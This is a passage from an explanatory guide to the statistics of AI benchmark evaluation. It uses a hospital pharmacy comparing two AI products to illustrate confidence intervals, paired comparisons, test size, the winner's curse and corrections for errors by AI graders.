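Keller and colleagues also propose a more ambitious method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it gives every system an ability and every question a difficulty, and links them through the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

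A system with an ability of 1.8 has about an 86% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, which the model sets at 0. Its chance is about 45% on a question with a difficulty of 2 and about 98% on one with a difficulty of −2. The evaluator estimates the ability and difficulties from the results. The generalized accuracy is the system's average chance over the whole spread of difficulties.

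The NIST team compared this approach with simpler ones on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the usual formula gave the widest intervals. Averaging several runs per question made them narrower, and the mixed model made them narrower still.

The statistical model also estimated how hard each question was. The chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A hospital could use such estimates to find suspicious questions in its own test, such as a supposedly easy one that every good system fails, and check the answer key for them.

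The extra precision depends on the log-odds formula and, in the usual version, on the assumption that the difficulties, or the effects of whatever groups the data fall into, follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers, shows how much the choice of model can affect a result. In a simple comparison, the difference in correctness between the best human reviewers and GPT-5.2 was borderline, with a p-value of .046 (the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real difference). In a mixed model of this kind, the p-value fell below .001. The paper attributes this to the mixed model's greater statistical power, which is a fair explanation if the assumptions hold.

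Researchers disagree about how safe the assumptions are. The *Conclusion* of Stanford AIMS Lab's book on AI measurement reports that closely related models, developed for human exams, fit AI benchmark data well. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) are more cautious, because a benchmark usually has far fewer test-takers and far more questions than a human exam, and the abilities of AI models may cluster instead of spreading out smoothly. NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions, and an evaluator who uses one should report those checks.

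The method would help the pharmacy little if it tested one system once on unrelated questions. With a single right or wrong answer per question, the pharmacy couldn't tell a hard question from an unlucky run. The method becomes useful when several systems answer the same questions several times.

### Small tests and perfect scores

Suppose 20 of the pharmacy's 200 questions concern blood thinners, and system A answered all 20 correctly. The textbook formula multiplies the accuracy, 1, by the error rate, 0, which gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. That interval is too narrow, because a system with a true accuracy of 90% would answer all 20 correctly in about one of every eight such tests.

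The formula relies on the central limit theorem, the statistical principle that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few questions or the score is close to 0% or 100%. The formula also estimates the spread from the observed score, so a perfect score gives an error bar of zero width, even if the model got it by luck.

Wilson's interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this by working backwards. It consists of every possible true accuracy for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that possible accuracy and not from the observed score. With z = 1.96, n questions and a score s, solving for the two ends gives:

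centre = (number correct + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²)

half-width = z × √[n × s × (1 − s) + z²/4] ÷ (n + z²)

Since z² is about 4, the centre is what the score would be if the evaluator added four imaginary answers, two right and two wrong. For 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. For all 200 questions, it runs from 80.5% to 90.1%, close to the textbook interval of 81.2% to 90.8%. The choice of method matters a great deal for the blood thinners but hardly at all for the pharmacy's overall score.

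A Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same interval. The evaluator starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each true accuracy is before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, 20 correct answers out of 20 give an interval from 83.9% to 99.9%. The evaluator can then say that the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in that range, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow. But that statement is only as reliable as the prior, and a different prior gives a different interval.

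Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared the methods by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They generated 80,000 artificial tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with known true accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, textbook intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even in small tests.

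The bootstrap, a popular alternative, also fell short. To bootstrap a score, a computer draws a new test of the same size from the original results, allowing repeats, and records its score. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. If a system got 20 out of 20, every draw will also score 20 out of 20, so the bootstrap gives the same zero-width interval as the textbook formula.

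Arawjo found an even larger gap when he tested methods for evalstats, his software for analysing small evaluations. On simulated tests of 15 right-or-wrong questions, bootstrap intervals contained the true score only 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals. He strongly advises against the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 questions.

The 69% is due in large part to the extreme cases in Arawjo's simulations, where true accuracies ranged from 2% to 98%. A system that is right 98% of the time will get a perfect score on 15 questions in about 74% of tests, and each time the bootstrap interval will miss the truth. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, the bootstrap interval contained the truth 86% of the time with 15 questions and 94% with 50. So the warning matters most when the test is very small and the system is very good, as when a hospital checks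 a strong product on one class of drug.

Miller's advice differs mainly because he has larger tests in mind. He recommends the textbook standard error when there are many questions, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that the textbook formula works with thousands of questions, but they decline to say how many are enough. They argue that evaluators should use the better methods at every size, since these are no worse on large tests. That seems the more practical rule for a single right-or-wrong score, because Wilson's interval takes only one extra line of code and evaluators don't have to decide whether, say, 200 questions are enough for the textbook formula.

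Arawjo also recommends Wilson's interval, but evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions. He chose this cutoff as a precaution, based only loosely on his simulations. An evaluator with ten correct answers out of ten could still report Wilson's interval, which runs from 72% to 100%, wide enough that readers should hesitate to rely on the result.

Accurate intervals are harder to get for small tests with related questions. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even Miller's clustered standard error gave intervals that contained the true value too rarely when there were few questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups did well. In Anglin's later simulations, a simpler method also worked. It uses Wilson's formula with the effective number of questions, reduced slightly to allow for the small number of groups. For the pharmacy's 50 patients, this gives an interval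 from about 77% to 92%. But her simulations used a within-group correlation of about 0.1, so they are only indirect evidence that the method works for a test where the correlation is 0.4.

### What a test without errors can prove

Suppose 70 of the pharmacy's questions, each about a different patient, involve dangerous interactions, and system A got all 70 right. The chief pharmacist wants to know how high the true error rate on such questions could still be.

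If the true error rate is e, the chance of a correct answer is 1 − e, and the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − e) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate that remains plausible is the one at which a perfect result would have happened only 5% of the time:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 70, this gives 4.2%. If the staff ask 1,000 such questions a year, the perfect result is still compatible with about 42 dangerous mistakes.

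| Independent cases, all correct | Error rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate 95% upper limit on the error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a pharmacy needs 299 cases without an error. If it plans a test that allows one error, it needs 473 cases.

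The limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of being wrong lies on the side that matters for safety. It is the one-sided form of the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method that Bowyer and colleagues find tends to be wider than necessary for ordinary scores. A two-sided 95% interval would put the upper limit for 70 cases at 5.1%, so a report should state which version it uses.

The cases must also be independent. Asking the same 70 questions five times may produce 350 correct answers, but it tests only 70 cases. Asking 300 questions about 75 patients may also count as far fewer than 300 independent cases. If the system always gets all the questions about one patient right or all of them wrong, the highest plausible error rate is 3.9% rather than 1%.

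### What the interval leaves out

Because these intervals account only for chance, they can't correct for a flawed set of questions.

Suppose that 60 of the pharmacy's 200 questions came from a public website, and that the model behind system A had seen them, with their answers, during training. If it got all 60 right from memory, it got 112 of the other 140 right, or 80%. Its accuracy on new questions is probably closer to 80% than to 86%, but the calculated interval would still run from 81% to 91%. Such leaks are a common enough worry that NIST started a testing programme in July 2026 with data that developers can't see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. Zhou and colleagues tried to limit leaks by using only the newest programming problems they could find, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule them out.

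A test can also contain the wrong mix of questions. If system A answered 160 of 180 questions about adults correctly but only 12 of 20 about children, its total would still be 172 out of 200. In a hospital where half of the questions concern children, its expected accuracy would be about 74%, well below the bottom of the interval. Adding more questions in the same proportions would narrow the interval without moving it closer to 74%.

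Other differences between a test and real use are harder to measure. The Princeton University researchers who wrote to NIST described a growing number of field reports of AI agents doing worse in practice than on benchmarks. A hurried pharmacist may leave out the patient's age or misspell a drug, and the vendor may update the model after the test. The grader may also have marked some answers wrongly, which needs a separate correction.

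The pharmacy can prevent some of these problems when it writes the test. It could draw questions at random from last month's log of staff questions, remove anything that identifies a patient, and keep the questions off the internet. The interval would then apply to the questions the hospital gets, at least until its patients or the system change.

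## Comparing two systems and choosing the size of the test

Suppose another company offers the hospital pharmacy a competing product, system B. The pharmacy puts the same 200 questions to it, once each, and it answers 180 correctly, or 90%, compared with 86% for system A. The 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 94% for system B and about 81% to 91% for system A. These intervals overlap, but the overlap doesn't establish whether the test can distinguish between the two systems. The chief pharmacist needs a different calculation for that.

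### Why overlapping intervals don't settle the matter

Two intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores is larger than their two half-widths added together. That is stricter than it should be, because chance is unlikely to push both scores that far in opposite directions at once. For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is:

√(first standard error² + second standard error²)

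If two systems' scores each have a standard error of 2.5 points, their 95% confidence intervals overlap until the scores are 9.8 points apart. But a difference of about 6.9 points is already statistically significant, meaning chance alone would produce one at least that large only about 5% of the time. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore good evidence that the systems differ, but systems whose intervals overlap may differ too.

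For the pharmacy, this formula gives 3.2 points, so the interval for system B's lead runs from −2.4 to +10.4 points. That is still too wide, because the formula is meant for systems that answered different sets of questions, one of which might have been easier. Systems A and B answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores and changed the gap much less.

A paired comparison takes advantage of this by matching the results question by question:

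| | System B right | System B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System A right | 164 | 8 |
| System A wrong | 16 | 12 |

The pharmacist scores each question +1 if only system B got it right, −1 if only system A did, and 0 otherwise. These scores average 0.04, the same 4-point lead. Their variance is the share of questions on which the systems differ (24 out of 200, or 0.12) minus the square of the average, which leaves 0.1184. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.4 points. The 95% interval for system B's lead now runs from about −0.8 to +8.8 points. If several questions were about the same patient, she would need the clustered version of this formula.

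Pairing helps more when the two systems tend to get the same questions wrong. The correlation between the pharmacy's two sets of results is 0.44. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. It calls the gain from pairing "free", but getting that gain requires the results for each question. Miller therefore asks developers to publish paired differences, with their standard errors and correlations.

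He illustrates the point with two fictional models. The first leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics problems. The second leads by 3.1 points on 164 programming problems and by 2.7 points on a multilingual test. Although the second model's leads are wider, only the first model's lead is statistically significant.

### Counting only the disagreements

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that questions on which both systems succeed, or both fail, carry no information about which is better. If systems A and B are equally good, each of their 24 disagreements is like a fair coin toss. The chance of 16 or more heads in 24 tosses is 7.6%. The pharmacy would have been equally interested in a lead for system A, so it doubles this figure to get a p-value of 0.15. This exact form of McNemar's test is suitable for small tests because it adds up coin-toss probabilities and needs no bell-curve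 approximation.

If the disagreements had split 10 to 2, the scores would still have been 180 and 172, but the p-value would have been 0.04. A reader cannot tell from the two scores alone which case applies.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used the test to check whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run had damaged it. They calculate that ignoring the pairing would typically overstate the uncertainty in such comparisons by a factor of about 2.2. With pairing, they could detect a loss as small as 0.3 points on about 20,000 questions. They wanted to know only whether the compressed model was worse, so they used a one-sided test, which halves the p-value. The pharmacist could do the same only if she had decided before seeing the results that a lead for system A would not matter to her.

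Kübler and colleagues also ran one unchanged model twice. About 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong, but its overall accuracy changed by only 0.02 points. A large number of disagreements between two systems therefore suggests that one is worse only if most of them favor the same system.

### How many questions the comparison needs

System B could be slightly worse or almost nine points better, so a p-value of 0.15 doesn't show that the two systems are equally good. If the products cost the same and the hospital had to choose today, system B would be the better bet, but the pharmacist would want stronger evidence if switching meant retraining the staff.

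Power is the chance that a test will find a statistically significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. If system B's true lead is 4 points and the systems disagree on 12% of questions, the 200-question test had only about 38% power. Evaluators usually aim for 80%, which requires:

number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of disagreements − difference²) ÷ difference²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For the pharmacy, 7.85 × 0.1184 ÷ 0.0016 gives about 580 questions. An unpaired comparison would need about 1,030.

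| True difference | Systems disagree on 6% of questions | 12% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 290 | 580 | 970 |
| 2 points | 1,170 | 2,350 | 3,920 |
| 1 point | 4,700 | 9,410 | 15,690 |

The pharmacist should base the difference in this formula on what would change her decision. A 4-point difference would mean 400 fewer wrong answers a year in a hospital that asks 10,000 questions a year, which may well justify a switch. The 4-point lead she observed is a poor guide to the true lead, which could easily be 2 points.

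She also shouldn't keep adding questions to the original 200 and recalculating until the p-value drops below 0.05, because each recalculation is another chance of a false positive. She could instead write 580 new questions, or decide in advance how many times to calculate the p-value and use a stricter threshold each time.

When failures are rare, comparing two systems takes a far larger test than showing that one system's error rate is below a limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines tests that try to provoke harmful answers. An evaluator needs about 4,670 prompts per model to detect a difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1% with 80% power, while 299 cases without an error are enough to show that a single system's error rate is below 1%. A hospital worried about dangerous interactions may therefore do better to set a maximum error rate and test each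 product against it than to ask which product is safer.

An evaluator who will repeat a comparison many times, such as after each vendor update, can save money by leaving out questions whose results never change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions accounted for 2,116 of the 2,472 disagreements between the original model and a heavily compressed one. The shortened test can still show that a system has got worse, but its score no longer estimates accuracy on ordinary questions.

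### How many runs per question

The pharmacy can also reduce uncertainty by asking each question several times and averaging. Miller gives an example for a single score, in which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 1. Question-sampling variation then contributes 1/12 to the variance of one answer and run-to-run variation contributes 1/6. With K runs per question, the variance of the score falls to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its single-run value:

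| Runs per question | Variance compared with one run | Width of the interval compared with one run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 6 | 44% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 58% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few runs. Miller generally advises stopping once the run-to-run variance, divided by the number of runs per question, K, is much smaller than the question-sampling variance.

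Real tests may offer less. The largest reduction in width that Zhou and colleagues found for any model on their programming problems, even with unlimited runs, was 23%. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs to measure both kinds of variation, then a formula that takes cost into account:

best number of runs = √[(run-to-run variance ÷ question-sampling variance) × (cost of a new question ÷ cost of a run)]

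The ratio of variances in their data is 0.28, so about five runs per question are best if writing and checking a new question costs as much as 100 runs. If a pharmacist has to grade each answer by hand, each run costs more, and when a new question costs only as much as four runs, one run is best. When good questions already exist, using more of them is usually better than repeating each one. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found that asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that spent the same budget more carefully.

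Evaluators can also run some questions more often than others. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, proposes running every question a few times, then adding runs where the results varied most. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed budget of 1,100 answers between new programming tasks and repeats. Their intervals were typically 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

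For a comparison between two systems, Miller's formula for the number of questions becomes:

number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V + a/K + b/K) ÷ difference²

V measures how much the gap between the two systems' chances of success varies from question to question, and a and b are their run-to-run variances. In his example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. He uses 1/9 for V, but his stated assumptions give 1/12, which changes those figures to 12.9 and 6.8. The same error affects his suggestion that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. With 1/12, his example needs about 730 questions to detect a 3-point difference, not the 969 he gives.

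Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated runs. In Miller's evenly spread example, a model at temperature zero gets the same half of the questions right on every run. The run-to-run variance disappears, but the question-sampling variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The single-run error bar stays the same width, and the evaluator can no longer narrow it by running the test again.

Wang found the same pattern in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Total variation was similar at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but at 0.2 more of it came from the questions. Lowering the temperature can also shift the score, as the earlier true/false example showed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, one coding agent's average fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero.

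### What Wang found by comparing every pair of models

An evaluator seldom knows V, a and b before a test, so Wang measured them on existing tests. The method, all-pairs comparison, calculates the paired standard error for every pair of models from their question-by-question results on a test. Wang applied it to more than 100,000 pairs across many tests.

On most tests, accuracy alone was enough to predict the paired standard error. If p is the accuracy of one of two similarly good models, the variance of the difference on one question is about p(1 − p), so the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single score. For system A this gives 2.45 points, compared with 2.43 calculated from the table of disagreements. The pharmacy's figures are invented, so the match is not evidence for the rule, but a reader could use the same calculation to check a published claim without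 the underlying data. For example, on a test with 500 tasks and scores near 79%, a lead of less than about 3.6 points is probably not significant.

Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which most questions are either very easy or very hard. Both systems have the same chance u of answering a given question correctly, and they answer independently. The variance of the difference between their scores on that question is 2u(1 − u). If u follows the U-shaped Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across questions, this variance averages exactly p(1 − p).

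Wang also found that run-to-run variation is usually larger than question-sampling variation once the comparison is paired. Pairing cancels much of the difficulty that the two models share, but it can't cancel the randomness in their separate answers. Averaging over several runs can therefore help a comparison far more than it helps a single score. Wang gives these approximate figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models with 50% accuracy:

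| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

A second example compares two versions of a model that started from the same point in training, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. In a paired analysis, the better version led by 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. When Wang averaged each task's results over five successive snapshots from training, the lead rose to 3.5 standard errors.

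Zhou and colleagues found only a small benefit from repetition, but they measured it on single scores, where differences in difficulty between questions remain, and their models answered very consistently. Even with pairing and five runs, they couldn't distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of 16 models.

The pharmacy can't know which pattern applies to systems A and B until it runs each question at least twice. If half of the paired variance were run-to-run variation, five runs per question would reduce the number of questions it needs from 580 to about 350. But it would then have to grade about 3,500 answers, three times as many as with one run per question.

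Wang lists several limits. All the data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the analysis doesn't adjust for related questions. The rule also works badly on multiple-choice tests when models score close to guessing. And with enough runs, an evaluator can show that a model with a 61% chance of answering each question correctly beats one with a 60% chance. Few users would notice that gap, so a statistically significant difference may not be worth paying for.

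Repeating runs on the same questions does not show whether a result holds for new ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends nine runs to detect a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, but those runs support a claim only about that benchmark's 500 tasks.

### Testing many systems at once

Five products make ten pairs. If all five were equally good and the pharmacy tested every pair at the 5% level, it would find on average one false difference for every two times it ran the full set of ten tests.

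The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten p-values would have to be below 0.005. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 10, the next with 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) applied Holm's method to 18 tests on six models, including some exact McNemar tests. The five pairs of runs on each task were not independent of one another, so the study also counted how many whole tasks improved or got worse.

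Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which examined language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, calculated this effect for comparisons among all pairs of 37 models. With 100 paired observations, the correction raised the smallest reliably detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Recovering the original sensitivity would take about three times as much data. A pharmacy can avoid this loss of sensitivity by naming one main comparison before the test.

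### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose five products all have a true accuracy of 86% and each answers the pharmacy's 200 questions. If their results are as correlated as those of systems A and B, the highest of the five scores will average about 88% by chance alone. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for it, because it is calculated as if the evaluator had chosen the system before seeing its score.

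In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect on 14 public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew random sets of tasks from each test, ranked the models again, and measured how far each new winner's score exceeded its score on the full test. After scaling for the size of the test, they estimated that the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high, with the largest excess on a test of only 50 tasks. To check the method, they chose winners on half of each test and scored them on the other half. Correcting the winners' scores for the estimated excess reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

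In Xu and colleagues' February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The correction lowered both scores by 0.9 percentage points, to 78.3%, and 13 entries had overlapping ranges of plausible ranks at the top. Seven of the 13 new records set in 2025 beat the previous one by less than 0.9 points. This suggests that some of them may not have been real improvements, but luck inflated the earlier records too, so a paired comparison of each new leader with the old one would be a better test.

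The same thing happens when a team tries many prompts (the instructions given to a model) and reports the best. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. On the questions used to choose it, the winning prompt scored on average 1 to 3 points above their reference value. Much of that gap probably exists because the winner really is better than the other shortlisted prompts, which the reference weights nearly equally, including the weaker ones. When they chose the prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other, the result was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winner's original score. This difference is a better estimate of the inflation and is still large enough to reverse a close decision.

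The most reliable protection is to choose using one set of questions and report the score on another. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studied models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, kept 600 questions out of the selection process. The pharmacy could use its existing 200 questions to pick the most promising of several rivals, then test that product and system A on 580 new ones. It would have only one comparison to make, and luck on the new questions could not have affected which systems were chosen for it.

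## When the grader makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the grader marked system A's 200 answers correctly. But the pharmacy's staff will get paragraphs of free text, and a model may well do the marking.

### Why a model often does the marking

Expert marking is slow and expensive. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria for judging the replies, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). A doctor who needed one minute per criterion would take about 800 hours to mark one system once, so the model GPT-4.1 does it instead. *GPBam* (2026), a test built on German public law exams, gives the same reason for using model graders, and adds that two sound solutions to a legal case can be worded very differently.

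Graders differ in how strict they are. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma-4-31B to grade the HealthBench answers of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and compared the scores with those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1. Gemma's scores were 6.9 points higher on the full test and 11.6 points higher on its hard questions, but 6.4 points lower on the part that uses only criteria that physicians agreed on. A hospital comparing two vendors' HealthBench scores should first check that both used the same grader.

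### How a grader's errors bias the score

A grader can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose the pharmacy's grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and system A's true accuracy is 86%. The grader accepts 95% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones:

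expected score = 0.95 × 86% + 0.20 × 14% = 84.5%

The score is only 1.5 points too low because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out here, which doesn't happen for every system. The same grader would give 65% to a system with a true accuracy of 60%, and 95% to a perfect one. It would also shrink the gap between systems. If system B's true accuracy is 90%, it would score 87.5%, so its 4-point lead would look like 3 points.

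As with any bias, adding questions only brings the score closer to the wrong value. With 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points to either side of 84.5% and will usually include the true value of 86%. With 10,000 questions, it would run from about 83.8% to 85.2% and exclude the true value. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated tests of 1,000 answers with a grader of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few accuracies where the grader's errors cancelled out.

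*Beyond Case Law* (2026) shows how large the bias can be. On GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, the grader and the human raters agreed 88.3% of the time, but the grader accepted 62.1% of the answers and the humans accepted 72.0%. In nearly all the disagreements, the grader rejected an answer that the humans accepted. The raters were two of the paper's authors working from official answers, not legal specialists, so the true bias may differ somewhat.

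A useless grader can also have a high agreement rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a grader that accepts most answers looks accurate whenever the system is usually right. A grader that accepted everything would agree with experts on 86% of system A's answers but detect no mistakes.

### Correcting for the grader's error rates

If the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra recovers the true accuracy. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening, where an imperfect test also misstates how common a condition is, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model graders:

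true accuracy = (score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For system A, this is (0.845 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.645 ÷ 0.75, which gives 86%.

Dividing by 0.75 also increases the random error by a third. On 200 questions, the standard error rises from 2.6 percentage points before the correction to 3.4 after it. A worse grader makes the divisor smaller and the error larger. When the divisor is zero, the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its marks carry no information about which answers are right.

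The 3.4 points would be right only if the pharmacy knew the grader's error rates exactly. In practice it has to estimate them from answers that experts have also marked, which adds two terms to the variance:

variance = [score × (1 − score) ÷ n + (1 − accuracy)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ w + accuracy² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ c] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here n is the number of test answers, and the experts' separate sample has w wrong answers and c correct ones. With 50 of each, system A's standard error rises to 5.0 points and the interval runs from about 76% to 96%. Most of the added uncertainty comes from the sensitivity, because most of system A's answers are correct. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend marking a small pilot sample before choosing the mix of correct and wrong answers. For this grader, their rule gives about 73 correct and 27 wrong answers,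 which lowers the standard error to 4.7 points.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used this correction to estimate how often two reviews of a paper made similar points. In a sample with known labels, the grader, GPT-5.4, correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs of comments and 91 of 94 different pairs. The researchers then used the grader on 65,704 pairs, and their intervals included the uncertainty from estimating its two error rates on samples of 70 and 94.

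But if experts are going to mark 100 answers anyway, they could mark 100 random answers from system A and report that score with a standard error of 3.5 points. Using the same 100 marks to correct the grader would only reduce this to 3.4 points, even if the grader marked an unlimited number of further answers. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in real data. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough for this correction to beat human marking alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier task for graders.

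### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the experts' time. It estimates the grader's average bias directly and doesn't need the two error rates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pharmacy takes 2,000 questions from its log and system A answers them all.

1. The grader marks all 2,000 answers.
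2. Pharmacists mark a random 200 of them without seeing the grader's marks. They accept 172, or 86.0%. The grader accepted 169 of the same 200, or 84.5%, so it is too strict by 1.5 points on average.
3. The grader accepted 1,539 of the other 1,800 answers, or 85.5%. Adding the 1.5 points gives an estimate of 87.0%.
4. The 85.5% has a standard error of 0.8 points. The estimate of the bias has a standard error of 1.9 points, because it rests on 200 answers and the two sets of marks differed on 15 of them (the grader was too strict on nine and too lenient on six). Together they give √(0.8² + 1.9²), or 2.1 points.

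A refined version, PPI++, starts from the pharmacists' 86.0% and uses the grader only to adjust for which answers happened to be sampled. The grader's acceptance rate was 1 percentage point higher on the other 1,800 answers than on the 200 in the sample, which suggests that the 200 were slightly harder. PPI++ adds the fraction of that point that minimizes the estimate's variance. Here the fraction is about 0.61, so the estimate is 86.6%. If the grader's marks were unrelated to the pharmacists', the fraction would be close to zero and the estimate would stay close to 86.0%.

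| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's marks on 1,800 answers, uncorrected | 85.5% | 0.8 points, ignoring the bias |
| Pharmacists' marks on 200 answers only | 86.0% | 2.5 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 87.4% | 2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 87.0% | 2.1 points |
| PPI++ | 86.6% | 1.8 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the older correction by sensitivity and specificity unless the grader is perfect. They compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using a random tenth of each set (between 40 and 50 votes) as the human marks. PPI++ gave 90% confidence intervals 27 to 30 points wide, while the older correction gave intervals of 76 to 96 points, which are too wide to be useful. For some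 combinations of grader and models, the interval from the grader's raw marks never contained the true value in 1,000 repetitions.

### Where the corrections fail

Lee and colleagues still prefer the older correction, mainly because they expect experts to mark a sample collected in advance, which may have a different share of correct answers from the test. In their simulation, this difference biased prediction-powered inference but not the correction by sensitivity and specificity, which needs only the grader's error rates to stay the same. The pharmacy can draw its sample at random from the answers it wants to score, so prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

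The grader's error rates may change with the system being graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but two graders' raw marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates increased these false gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with intervals that excluded zero. Both graders were much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen 2.5. PPI++ with separate expert marks for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

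Fiedler therefore recommends that evaluators report the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals, and weaken their claims when either measure is low or differs between systems. The pharmacists therefore have to mark some of system B's answers too, because they can't reuse what they learned about the grader from system A.

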